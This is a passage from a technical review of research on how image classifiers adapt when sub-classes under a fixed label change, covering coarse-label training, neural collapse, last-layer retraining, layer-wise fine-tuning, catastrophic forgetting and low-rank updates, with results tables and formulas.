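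The features learned from coarse labels were also useful for other tasks. When Huh and colleagues continued training the networks to recognise 397 kinds of scene, the network first trained on 1,000 labels reached 52.2% accuracy and the one first trained on 127 labels reached 48.7%. A network trained from random weights reached 35.7%. Because this experiment also retrained the lower layers, it shows that coarse labels provide a good starting point, but it doesn't show that the features were sufficient without retraining.

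Huh and colleagues then asked whether a network trained on fine labels groups those classes into coarse categories. It did so for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, but not for tools or home appliances. Features seem to follow visual similarity more than the meaning of a label. This fits the BREEDS results, in which output-layer retraining gets closer to source accuracy on Living-17 than on Non-living-26. However, Non-living-26 also has more label classes, which could also explain the difference.

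A phenomenon called neural collapse seems to contradict these findings. Late in training, the features of all the training pictures with the same label move towards a single point. One measure of this compares the spread within label classes to the spread between them:

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of label classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how pictures scatter around the average of their label class, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how those averages scatter around the overall average. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them and by $C$. If the formula gave zero, all the training pictures of vehicles would have identical features.

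In practice the measure gets very small without reaching zero, and the remaining variation can be informative. Suppose one feature is about 10.00 for bicycles and 10.02 for buses, with a scatter of 0.001 within each kind, and is close to 0 for all mammals. Bicycles and buses look collapsed because the gap between them is tiny compared with their distance from mammals. But a linear layer can still separate them by multiplying this feature by 1,000, which puts them 20 units apart with a scatter of only 1.

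Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this kind of structure in real networks. They merged the ten labels of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as planes with dogs, and trained ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original labels. An automatic procedure recovered ten groups from the features, and a linear classifier trained on those groups reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-way test, about as good as ordinary training on the ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

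Planes and dogs are easy to tell apart, which makes this a favourable case. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu therefore repeated the experiment with the 20 official label classes of CIFAR-100. In "vehicles 1", the network's features mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pick-up trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped. The features separated the sub-classes much better when the researchers grouped all 100 at random. The CIFAR-10 structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, so training on coarse labels does not always preserve it.

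The training data in that experiment included all five kinds of vehicle. The experiment shows that a network can keep buses distinct from bicycles even when no label requires it. But a network trained only on bicycles and motorcycles had no pictures of buses to learn this distinction from.

### How much detail coarse training removes

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, measured the loss of detail on the BREEDS tasks and CIFAR-100. They trained one network on coarse labels and another on fine labels, with pictures of every sub-class in both cases. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using one labelled picture per sub-class. The classifier had to choose among all the sub-classes of the dataset:

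| Dataset | Sub-classes | Features from coarse labels (%) | Features from fine labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 68 | 33.8 | 59.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 104 | 33.5 | 47.7 |
| Entity-13 | 260 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Entity-30 | 240 | 24.0 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 27.4 | 28.8 |

Models trained on coarse labels lose a great deal of detail on BREEDS and almost none on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 experiment used a smaller network and much smaller pictures, so there may have been less detail to lose. On BREEDS, coarse features do worst relative to fine ones on Entity-13 and Entity-30, which are also the two tasks where retraining the output layer recovers the smallest share of the loss. This suggests that the two problems have a common cause, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

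Longer training on coarse labels can make the learned features less useful. When Bukchin and colleagues increased training from 200 to 800 passes through the data, accuracy with features learned from coarse labels fell from 33.8% to 29.1% on Living-17 and from 17.5% to 11.2% on Entity-13, while accuracy with features learned from fine labels rose on both. This resembles Tahir and colleagues' theoretical result that training removes whatever the source task does not use. Santurkar and colleagues trained their Living-17 networks for 450 passes, so a shorter schedule might have left features that suited the new sub-classes better. We can't tell from these experiments, because the two groups measured different tasks.

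To label a bus correctly after a swap, a network has to tell it apart from things outside the vehicle class, but not from a train. Bukchin and colleagues reported accuracy on these two kinds of distinction separately for Living-17. With coarse features, the classifier chose the right label class 81.4% of the time, but it chose the right sub-class among the four in a label class only 37.0% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With features from a network trained on the same pictures without labels, accuracy was 27.4% on label classes and 47.7% within them. Features that separate sub-classes better can therefore be much worse at separating label classes, which is the distinction a swap of sub-classes requires.

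Some of the lost detail remains in the network's lower layers. In one version, Bukchin and colleagues placed two extra layers between the features and the output layer during training and removed them afterwards. This raised one-picture accuracy on the sub-classes of Entity-13 from 17.5% to 31.2%, and on those of Living-17 from 33.8% to 37.4%. Apparently the layers closest to the output lose the most detail. But accuracy on the label classes of Living-17 fell from 81.4% to 50.8%, so these less specialised features are harder for a linear classifier to use with only one example of each sub-class.

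Their own method avoids most of this trade-off by adding a second training objective, which pushes pictures within a label class apart in directions that do not move them away from the class as a whole. On Living-17 it reached 84.3% on label classes and 48.8% within them. The method changes source training, so it only helps an operator who plans for new sub-classes in advance.

One experiment in the same paper tested sub-classes that were missing from training. The network trained on half of Living-17's sub-classes with coarse labels, and the linear classifier then had to distinguish the other half using one picture of each. With the two extra layers used in training, it scored 43.1% on the favourable split and 36.7% on the adversarial one, where guessing would give about 3%. The features therefore carry over to unseen animals. The distance between old and new sub-classes made a clear difference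 here, but almost none when Santurkar and colleagues retrained the output layer on thousands of target pictures per label class. A greater distance may mainly increase the number of examples an output layer needs, but this is a guess, because the experiments also differ in what the classifier has to predict.

### Training on a hierarchy of labels

Coarse labels could also do more if the network had to learn how they relate to each other. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, gave ResNet-18 several output layers, one for each level of a hierarchy. For a picture of a dog, the first predicts "mammal", the second "carnivore" and the third "dog". A picture contributes to the training of a later output layer only if the earlier ones have classified it correctly. The network trains on source pictures alone, and the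 researchers tested it on new sub-classes without any retraining:

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | Training on the hierarchy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| Non-living-26 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Entity-30 | 49.6 | 50.3 |

The gain on Living-17 is an average over five training runs, and Mukherjee and colleagues found gains of about 3 points on two other choices of target sub-classes. An older method that uses the same hierarchy, but trains every output layer on every picture, reached 58.8% on Living-17. So about half of the improvement there comes from the extra labels and the rest from how the network trains on them. The mistakes on Living-17 also became less serious, as the average number of steps through the hierarchy from the predicted class to the correct one fell by about 11%.

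These gains are much smaller than the 25 points that an ordinary ResNet-18 gains on Living-17 when its output layer is retrained on labelled target pictures. They are also no larger than the differences between laboratories, since Su and colleagues got 61.4% on the same task from ordinary training of the same design. The gains may be small because the hierarchy adds labels above the label class. A network that learns that bears and dogs are both carnivores may develop features that polar bears share, but it still has no information about polar bears themselves.

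### Why new output weights can fix a misleading background

The title of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) seems to contradict the BREEDS result. The paper's method retrains the output layer on a small set of pictures in which every group is equally common, where a group is a combination of a label and a misleading attribute, such as waterbirds in front of land. The rationale is that ordinary training already produces good enough features for the label itself, but the output layer gives too much weight to the misleading ones.

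For example, suppose a network has two features. The first is 1 for a waterbird's body and −1 for a land bird's, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the background matches the bird in most training pictures, the output layer may learn to add the first feature to twice the second, with a positive score meaning "waterbird".

| Picture | Features | Score with old weights (1, 2) | Score with new weights (1, 0) |
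|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Land bird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| Land bird on water | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The old weights misclassify both unusual combinations, while the new ones get everything right using the same features. This is possible because the network already computes a feature for the bird's body. It could learn that feature in training because the source contains waterbirds and land birds in both settings, although some combinations are rare. When trains replace bicycles, the source may contain nothing that requires the network to learn the features of a train.

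So the two results are compatible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found that rebalancing the data for the output layer helped a great deal with misleading attributes and not at all with subgroups that were missing from training. Even for misleading attributes, "sufficient" may be too strong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

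### When freezing a pretrained network works better

Kumar and colleagues report that retraining only the output layer gave higher target accuracy than full fine-tuning on several shifts, including those in Living-17 and Entity-30. This is harder to reconcile with the BREEDS results because it involves the same tasks.

They started from a pretrained network, though, and retrained using only labelled source pictures. In Living-17, this means fitting the output layer to sloth bears and American black bears and testing it on polar bears. Full fine-tuning can distort features that would have suited polar bears, and freezing those features prevents this. The experiment measures which method does less harm to a network that may already have suitable features. Santurkar and colleagues measured whether a network that had never trained on the target sub-classes could classify them using its old features,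 once it had labelled examples of them.

| Experiment | Did the frozen layers train on the target groups? | Labels for retraining | Result of retraining only the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds | Yes, though some groups are rare | A small set with all groups equally common | Better accuracy on the worst group |
| New sub-classes, source-trained network | No | Many target pictures | Recovers 58% to 81% of the loss, but training every layer on the target does better |
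| New sub-classes, pretrained network | Probably, during pretraining | Source pictures only | Higher target accuracy than full fine-tuning |

Kumar and colleagues' other results agree with BREEDS. When the test pictures came from the same distribution as the retraining pictures, full fine-tuning did better than retraining only the output layer, because the latter cannot adapt the features to the task. This applies to an operator who has labelled pictures of the new sub-classes, since the model then retrains on the target distribution. The advantage of freezing the features applies when those labels are missing.

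They also tested combining the two methods by retraining the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. This beat full fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data. The order matters because a poorly fitted output layer causes large changes to the features at the start of fine-tuning, and fitting it first reduces those changes. The size of the necessary change therefore depends partly on the procedure, which weakens any claim that a certain kind of shift requires a large one.

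### Large pretrained models

Large models such as CLIP may already have features for most everyday objects. The CIFAR-100 test by Muttenthaler and colleagues, described earlier, provides some evidence for this. They measured how reliably pictures from other label classes stand out as unusual when the test sub-classes are new. Instead of fitting an output layer, they compared each test picture with its five nearest neighbours among the training pictures.

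A model with the same design as the version of CLIP that scored 73.7 on new sub-classes, but pretrained on about two billion captioned pictures from the LAION collection, scored 89.7. Neither model was adapted, so the 16-point difference came from the choice of pretraining data. A larger and more varied collection may simply contain more pictures of the supposedly new sub-classes.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted the features with a single linear map, $h \mapsto Ah + a$. They chose $A$ and $a$ so that distances between features would better match people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, while pictures that had been close neighbours stayed close. The weaker version of CLIP improved from 73.7 to 87.1 on the new sub-classes, and the stronger one from 89.7 to 93.9. Neither improvement required pictures of the target sub-classes with CIFAR-100 labels.

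A linear map cannot add information to the features. An output layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, applied to the adjusted features, computes

$$W(Ah + a) + b = (WA)h + (Wa + b)$$

which another output layer could compute directly from the original features. So whatever the map allowed the model to recognise was already there, but the distances between pictures gave it too little weight. For the weaker version of CLIP, much of the difficulty with new sub-classes was apparently due to the arrangement of the features. With enough labelled target pictures, retraining the output layer could correct that arrangement without any help from human judgements.

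Pretraining does not always prepare a model for new sub-classes, even in 2026. The frozen ImageNet network that Su and colleagues tested on sub-classes from outside its pretraining data lost 28.0 points. The test included no labelled target pictures for learning new output weights, so that loss combines the effects of poor features and wrong weights, as the unadapted scores in BREEDS do. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not compare a retrained output layer with full fine-tuning on the target either. Their results make it likely that large models have a smaller shortfall on everyday objects, but do not establish whether it disappears. A convincing test would need sub-classes missing from the pretraining data, and enough labelled pictures of them to train the output layer alone and, for comparison, the whole network.

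## Which layers have to change, and by how much

Retraining the output layer does not recover all the accuracy that a source-trained network loses on new sub-classes, so recovering the rest requires changing earlier layers. This does not show which layers need to change, or whether the change is larger than the one a global shift requires. Whether it is larger depends heavily on how the change is measured, and Ji and colleagues do not say how they would measure it.

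### Five ways to measure a change

A change to a network could be larger in any of these senses:

- The retraining has to reach further below the output layer.
- More weights have to be free to change.
- The weights move further from their old values.
- More labelled target images are needed to reach a given accuracy.
- Accuracy drops more along the straight line between the old and new weights.

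These measures can rank the same two shifts in opposite orders. Correcting for a red tint means changing the first layer, the farthest from the output, but if that layer has 64 filters, adjusting 64 constants is enough. Correcting for a label flip means changing only the output layer, but it replaces every row of that layer's weights, so they move a long way. This repair needs only one picture of each class to work out the new numbering.

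For distance, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, use the relative displacement of a group of weights,

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert \theta_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

where the bars denote the length of the list of weights. This ratio can be large even if the network's behaviour does not change at all. Take a network with one feature, $f(x) = v\,\text{ReLU}(bx)$, and let $v = b = 1$. Raising $b$ to 10 and lowering $v$ to 0.1 gives the same output for every input, but the weights have moved a distance of about 9, more than six times their original length.

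The same example is a problem for the straight-line measure, which tests the network with weights $(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + t\,\theta_{\text{new}}$ at several values of $t$ between 0 and 1. Halfway along, $b = 5.5$ and $v = 0.55$, so the output for any positive input is about three times too high. The loss therefore rises and falls again, and researchers call this rise a barrier, even though the networks at the two ends compute exactly the same thing.

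Barriers also depend on the starting weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports clear barriers between two networks trained from random weights, even when both start from the same ones, but none between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) distinguishes paths with no barrier, a barrier or a plateau, and cites earlier evidence that larger movements in weight space make an uneven path more likely. Distance and barriers are therefore related, but both depend on the training run as well as the shift.

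### Training one block at a time

Lee and colleagues tested how many layers have to train, and which ones. For the two BREEDS tasks they used ResNet-50, which has four blocks of convolutional layers followed by the output layer. They trained it on the source and then fine-tuned it on 50 target images per label class, 850 in all for Living-17 and 1,500 for Entity-30. In each run they fine-tuned either the whole network or one block with everything else frozen. They tried three learning rates, used accuracy on held-out target images to decide when to stop training, and repeated each experiment three times.

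The other tasks covered global shifts and output-level shifts. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain corrupted pictures, and CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the labels. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a misleading attribute goes with the label in the source but not in the target. CelebA, for example, asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, which in the source correlates with gender. These are the accuracies on new target pictures, with standard errors in brackets:

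| Task | Unadapted (%) | All layers trained (%) | Best single block (%) | Location of the best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | 52.6 | 79.9 (0.7) | 82.8 (0.6) | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 (0.2) | 51.6 (0.1) | First |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 (0.7) | 93.2 (0.3) | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 (0.6) | 81.2 (0.6) | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 (0.4) | 93.8 (0.1) | Output layer |
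| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 (1.2) | 89.9 (1.2) | Output layer |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 (1.3) | 86.2 (0.8) | Output layer |

On Living-17 the best block beats full fine-tuning by only 0.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that freezing most of the network does no harm there, but not that it helps. The 1.9-point gain on Entity-30 is a little more than twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence from three runs.

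Training one block was enough for every kind of shift. A swap of sub-classes therefore requires training no more blocks than a corruption does, although it requires training a different block.

Counting weights gives a different answer, because the blocks of ResNet-50 differ enormously in size:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Weights | Share of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 9,500 | less than 0.1 |
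| Block 1 | 0.2 million | 1 |
| Block 2 | 1.2 million | 5 |
| Block 3 | 7.1 million | 30 |
| Block 4 | 15.0 million | 64 |
| Output layer, for 17 label classes | 35,000 | 0.1 |

The middle blocks, 2 and 3, have 6 and 33 times as many weights as block 1, respectively. By this measure, the swaps in Living-17 and Entity-30 took a larger change than the corruptions in ImageNet-C, as Ji and colleagues' claim implies. But the blocks grow because the network's designers doubled the number of filters from one block to the next, which has nothing to do with sub-classes. The repair also may not need every weight in a freed block. A low-rank change to block 3 might work just as well with far fewer adjustable numbers.

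The size of the blocks is a problem for the location result too. A middle block might do better than block 1 only because it has more weights to fit the target pictures with. Lee and colleagues provide a partial check by repeating the Living-17 experiment with a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Its transformer layers are all the same size, so later ones have no built-in advantage:

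| Layers trained | Accuracy on Living-17 target (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 (1.9) |
| Block 1 | 75.3 (1.9) |
| Block 2 | 81.6 (1.2) |
| Block 3 | 86.1 (0.7) |
| Block 4 | 82.9 (1.5) |
| Last layer | 72.6 (1.3) |
| All | 77.3 (0.4) |

This is good evidence for the location claim. Training the last layer gained 7.0 points, while training block 3 gained 20.5. The gains also peak clearly in the later middle of the network, and block size does not explain this pattern.

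Full fine-tuning did surprisingly badly here, at 77.3%, compared with 92.8% for the much smaller ResNet-50. This suggests that some of the advantage of a single block comes from avoiding unstable training. Further tests on satellite images point the same way. The task there is to recognise 62 kinds of building or land use, the target pictures come from Africa, and fine-tuning uses only one labelled target picture per class. Lee and colleagues consider this close to a feature-level shift because buildings differ in shape and spacing between regions. They got these results with different networks and training procedures:

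| Layers trained | ViT-B/16 with SGD (%) | ViT-B/16 with AdamW (%) | ViT-L/14 with AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| First three blocks | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |
| All | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |

In the smaller network, training the last three blocks was clearly best with both SGD and AdamW, two methods for turning the gradient of the loss into changes to the weights. In the larger network, ViT-L/14, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and training the last layer alone came within 0.6 points of training everything. The choice seems to matter less when the starting network is better, at least with so few target pictures.

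None of these experiments compares how much target data the different shifts need. On CIFAR-C, training the early layers helped even with one target image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew. A fair test of the size claim in terms of target data would need the same measurements for a swap of sub-classes, starting from a similar loss of accuracy.

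### The best place to repair a network and the place that is wrong

If training block 3 works best after a swap, it is tempting to conclude that block 3 was at fault. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that allows a check on this inference. They took a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights of one part, and then trained each part in turn on clean pictures. Here the damaged part is known:

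| Part trained | Noise in block 1 (%) | Noise in block 2 (%) | Noise in block 3 (%) | Noise in output layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Output layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Training the damaged part always worked. When the noise was in one of the three blocks, training any other single part did much worse. When the noise was in the output layer, training block 3 worked just as well as training the output layer, since block 3 could learn features that suited the faulty output weights. But when the noise was in block 3, training the output layer reached only 62.0%.

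After sub-classes are swapped, fine-tuning the output layer works less well than fine-tuning a middle block. This gap is stronger evidence that the old features were bad than the middle block's success alone, because an output layer with enough data can correct any error in its own weights. The middle block could succeed just by compensating for wrong output weights.

### Starting from weights that already know the target

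The most serious objection to the BREEDS results is that the model had already trained on all the target sub-classes, because Lee and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Their source training on Living-17 and Entity-30 was also brief, with three passes through the data for the output layer alone and two more for the whole network. By comparison, Santurkar and colleagues trained on Living-17 for 450 passes from random weights.

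Before any adaptation, the pretrained ResNet-50 classifies 80.7% of the Living-17 target pictures correctly, compared with 58.2% for the one trained from scratch. For Entity-30, the figures are 58.6% and 51.2%. Lee and colleagues therefore measured something closer to reconnecting familiar animals to a coarse label than to learning unfamiliar ones. Changing one block may be enough for the first task but not the second, so these experiments probably underestimate the change that a real swap requires.

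The overlap should also have favoured retraining the output layer, but retraining a middle block worked better. This would make the location result more impressive, unless source training had damaged the features and retraining the middle block only repaired that damage.

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks on some of the classes they had already been trained to recognize, then tested them on the rest. In one case, accuracy on the classes absent from the fine-tuning data fell from about 23% to 3%. Yet the features for the absent classes had usually improved, which Mai and colleagues showed by ignoring the output layer and assigning each picture to the class with the closest average features. Accuracy fell because the output layer now gave systematically higher scores to the classes in the fine-tuning data. Adding one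 constant to the scores of all the absent classes largely corrected this.

This suggests that a few passes over black bears would leave the features for polar bears intact. But the result was robust only with SGD. Lee and colleagues used Adam for source training on BREEDS, and with Adam, Mai and colleagues saw noticeable damage to the absent classes unless the learning rate and weight decay were small enough. So damage during source training could still explain the success of the middle block.

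### Choosing the layers automatically

Testing every block separately takes as many training runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that would identify the right layers in a single run. Their best candidate is the relative gradient norm. For each table of weights or list of constants $\theta$, with gradient $g$, it is

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

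The training procedure uses the gradient to change the weights in a way that reduces the loss on the target pictures. Dividing the length of a layer's gradient by the length of its weights makes layers comparable. A gradient of length 0.2 on weights of length 10 gives a ratio of 0.02, while a gradient of length 0.1 on weights of length 1 gives 0.1, so the second layer is treated as needing more change. After each pass through the data, the method scales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. Layers with low ratios barely change, though the method does not have to freeze any layer completely.

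This method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks, with 93.5% on Living-17 and 80.6% on Entity-30. When Lee and colleagues damaged one block with noise, the method gave that block more weight. On CIFAR-Flip, it reached only 87.7%, compared with 93.8% from training the output layer alone. A second method, which freezes layers whose gradients vary too much from image to image, also reached 93.5% on Living-17 but only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

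A later test of a similar idea was discouraging. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into seven groups of layers and ranked them by the size of their gradients on misclassified images. An earlier version of the paper had proposed using this ranking to choose which three groups to retrain. Pasichnyk then tried all 35 choices of three. Retraining the recommended three removed 7 of 453 errors and ranked 11th, so a random choice would do at least as well 31% of the time. The best choice removed 18 errors, and the worst added 20.

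Those differences are at most 0.2 points of accuracy on 10,000 test pictures, and the experiment involved no distribution shift. The ranking also did better at its extremes. Choices that included the top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4, and the most harmful choices included the lowest-ranked groups. The result is weak evidence against the relative gradient norm, but it is a good reason to compare any such rule with all the alternatives, as Lee and colleagues did for single blocks.

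*Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks changes in Fisher information during fine-tuning to decide which groups of weights still need to adapt and when to freeze the rest. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. With this method, the choice of layers can change during training, whereas surgical fine-tuning fixes it at the start.

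### Swapping sub-classes without pretraining

An experiment on CIFAR-100 avoids the problem of pretrained weights. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained convolutional networks on one set of sub-classes and then on another under the same labels. In one version, whales replaced dolphins, oranges replaced apples, televisions replaced lamps, willows replaced maples and motorcycles replaced bicycles. Each network had a single output layer throughout and no input indicating which set a picture came from. They trained on each set for 60 or 90 passes through the data, long enough to fit the training pictures.

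To find out where the network had changed, Ramasesh and colleagues passed the same pictures through it before and after the second round of training. They compared the numbers that each layer produced, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ are tables with one row per picture and one column per number that the layer computes, with each column's average subtracted. The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With only one column in each table, the formula gives the squared correlation between them. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers are the same up to rotation and overall scale, so the rescaling in the one-feature example above does not lower the score.

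In ResNet, VGG and DenseNet networks, the layers near the input changed little and the layers near the output changed the most. The scores alone do not show which weights changed, because each layer works on the output of the layers below it and small early changes can accumulate. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore also froze the lowest layers of a ResNet during the second round of training, and this hardly affected its accuracy on the new sub-classes.

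So the lowest layers do not have to change when one kind of object replaces another in CIFAR-100, even if the network has had no other training. This fits Lee and colleagues' results on BREEDS, although Ramasesh and colleagues' evidence is for change in the top of the network, not specifically its middle. Their evidence does not settle how large the change is, because they did not test the same networks on images with a red tint or a blur for comparison. A large change in the top layers during unrestricted training also does not prove that so much change was necessary.

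### What happens to the old sub-classes

Training on the new sub-classes also lowers accuracy on the old ones, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters a great deal if the old sub-classes remain alongside the new ones or might return, but not if an old sub-class, such as bicycles, will never appear again.

In a related experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues showed most directly where in the network the forgetting occurs. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two sets of five and trained a network on one set and then the other, with a separate output layer for each. They then restored some layers to their values from the end of the first round of training. Restoring the layers nearest the output brought back much more of the lost accuracy than restoring the layers nearest the input.

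The network still contained much of the information about the old classes. In the same experiment, DenseNet's accuracy on the first five classes fell from 86.9% to 47.5%, but a new linear classifier given the activations from all the layers reached 80.2%. A classifier fitted in the same way to an untrained network reached only 44.7%. After forgetting, the classifier relied more on earlier layers. This suggests that, after a swap of sub-classes, a network adapted to motorcycles would still have much of the information it needs to recognise bicycles, though its output layer might not use it.

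Mai and colleagues found that they could correct for absent classes by adding a constant to those classes' scores, because each class had its own row in the output layer. This correction does not work in a swap. Bicycles and buses share the "vehicle" row, so adding a constant raises the score equally for both.

Ramasesh and colleagues also asked which label classes lose accuracy when only some of them change. They trained on six label classes from CIFAR-100, then replaced foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons under "medium mammals", and hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels under "small mammals". Of the four unchanged label classes, "large carnivores", which contained bears and leopards, lost more accuracy than electrical devices, food containers or vehicles.

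A simplified model explains why. Suppose that the features $g$ are frozen after the first round and only the output layer trains. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the scores $f$ for an old picture $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \big(g(x) \cdot g(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new training pictures $x'$ and $L$ is the loss. New pictures affect an old one only to the extent that their features overlap with it. If a raccoon has the features (1, 0, 0), a bear (1, 1, 0) and a lawn-mower (0, 0, 1), the raccoon's overlap with the bear is 1 and with the lawn-mower 0. A step that raises the "medium mammals" score for the raccoon raises it by the same amount for the bear, and has no effect on the lawn-mower.

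In this model, overlap between sub-classes is harmless when they share a label class. If buses share features with bicycles, training on buses raises the "vehicle" score for both, which is correct. New sub-classes can cause forgetting when they resemble a different label class. This is a reason to expect more forgetting in CIFAR-100, where streetcars and buses belong to different vehicle classes, than in a dataset whose label classes follow appearance more closely. Real networks also change their features, so the model covers only part of the effect.

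Two common remedies both work by keeping the top layers stable. One mixes stored pictures of the old sub-classes into the new training data. The other, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered for the old pictures:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When Ramasesh and colleagues strengthened either remedy, the upper layers' activations changed less. Requiring the network to keep its old sub-classes therefore changes how far the weights move, even if the new sub-classes are the same. The size of the change is hard to interpret without knowing whether the network had to keep the old sub-classes.

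### Transformers and low-rank updates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from convolutional networks to large pretrained transformers, and from training whole blocks to adding low-rank changes (LoRA). The closest counterpart to comparing a tint with a swap comes from robotics. Syed and colleagues studied five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They trained one region of each model at a time and measured its relative displacement $\rho$.

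Changes in appearance, such as a warm tint and noise, moved the weights most in the part of the model that processes images. New objects moved them most in that part and in the part that produces the robot's actions. The same regions changed most in all five models and on two sets of simulated tasks. Within a single model and shift, the weights in some regions moved about ten times as far as in others. So where a pretrained transformer changes depends on the kind of shift, much as Lee and colleagues found for image classifiers.

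They then used an automatic estimate of these requirements to decide how many adjustable weights to add to a 7.5-billion-weight model controlling a real robot arm. The method added 37 million for a change in lighting and 60 million, about 1.6 times as many, for replacing a kettle with a toy teapot. The two shifts did equal harm to the unadapted model, which succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts under each. The adapted models succeeded in 27 attempts under the new lighting and 26 with the teapot.

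This is some of the best available support for the size claim, but it has two weaknesses. Syed and colleagues did not report whether 37 million weights, distributed in the same way, would have been enough for the teapot. A teapot also needs a different grip from a kettle, so the correct action changes along with the picture, whereas a bus and a bicycle have the same label. Syed and colleagues describe $\rho$ as a practical indicator of where to adapt, not as proof that a region had to change.

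Their results also suggest that changing one region is not always enough. When they combined all the shifts in simulation, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, had a success rate of 56.1% with the whole budget in the region with the highest cost. Spreading the same budget evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing it according to estimated cost gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from full fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) likewise reports that the importance of low-rank changes varies with depth, with some early layers important across tasks and the important middle and late layers depending on the task.

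Other work suggests that transformers can handle some global shifts with very small changes, which need not be near the input. *NEO* (2025) found that corruptions such as reduced contrast move the final features of different pictures in a partly shared direction. Subtracting a common vector $d$ from the features therefore undoes part of the damage. The output layer can do this by changing only its constants, from $b$ to $b - Wd$, which is 1,000 numbers for 1,000 label classes. This result supports the size claim but contradicts the simple rule that input-level shifts need repairs near the input. There is no obvious reason why a swap of sub-classes would move the features of buses and hamsters in the same direction, so a repair this small is probably available only for global shifts.

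Experiments on adapting CLIP without labels partly agree. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports that adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, works well for corrupted images. This approach is less competitive on datasets with finely divided categories that are far from the training data. However, those datasets have their own labels, so they don't test swaps of sub-classes under a fixed label.

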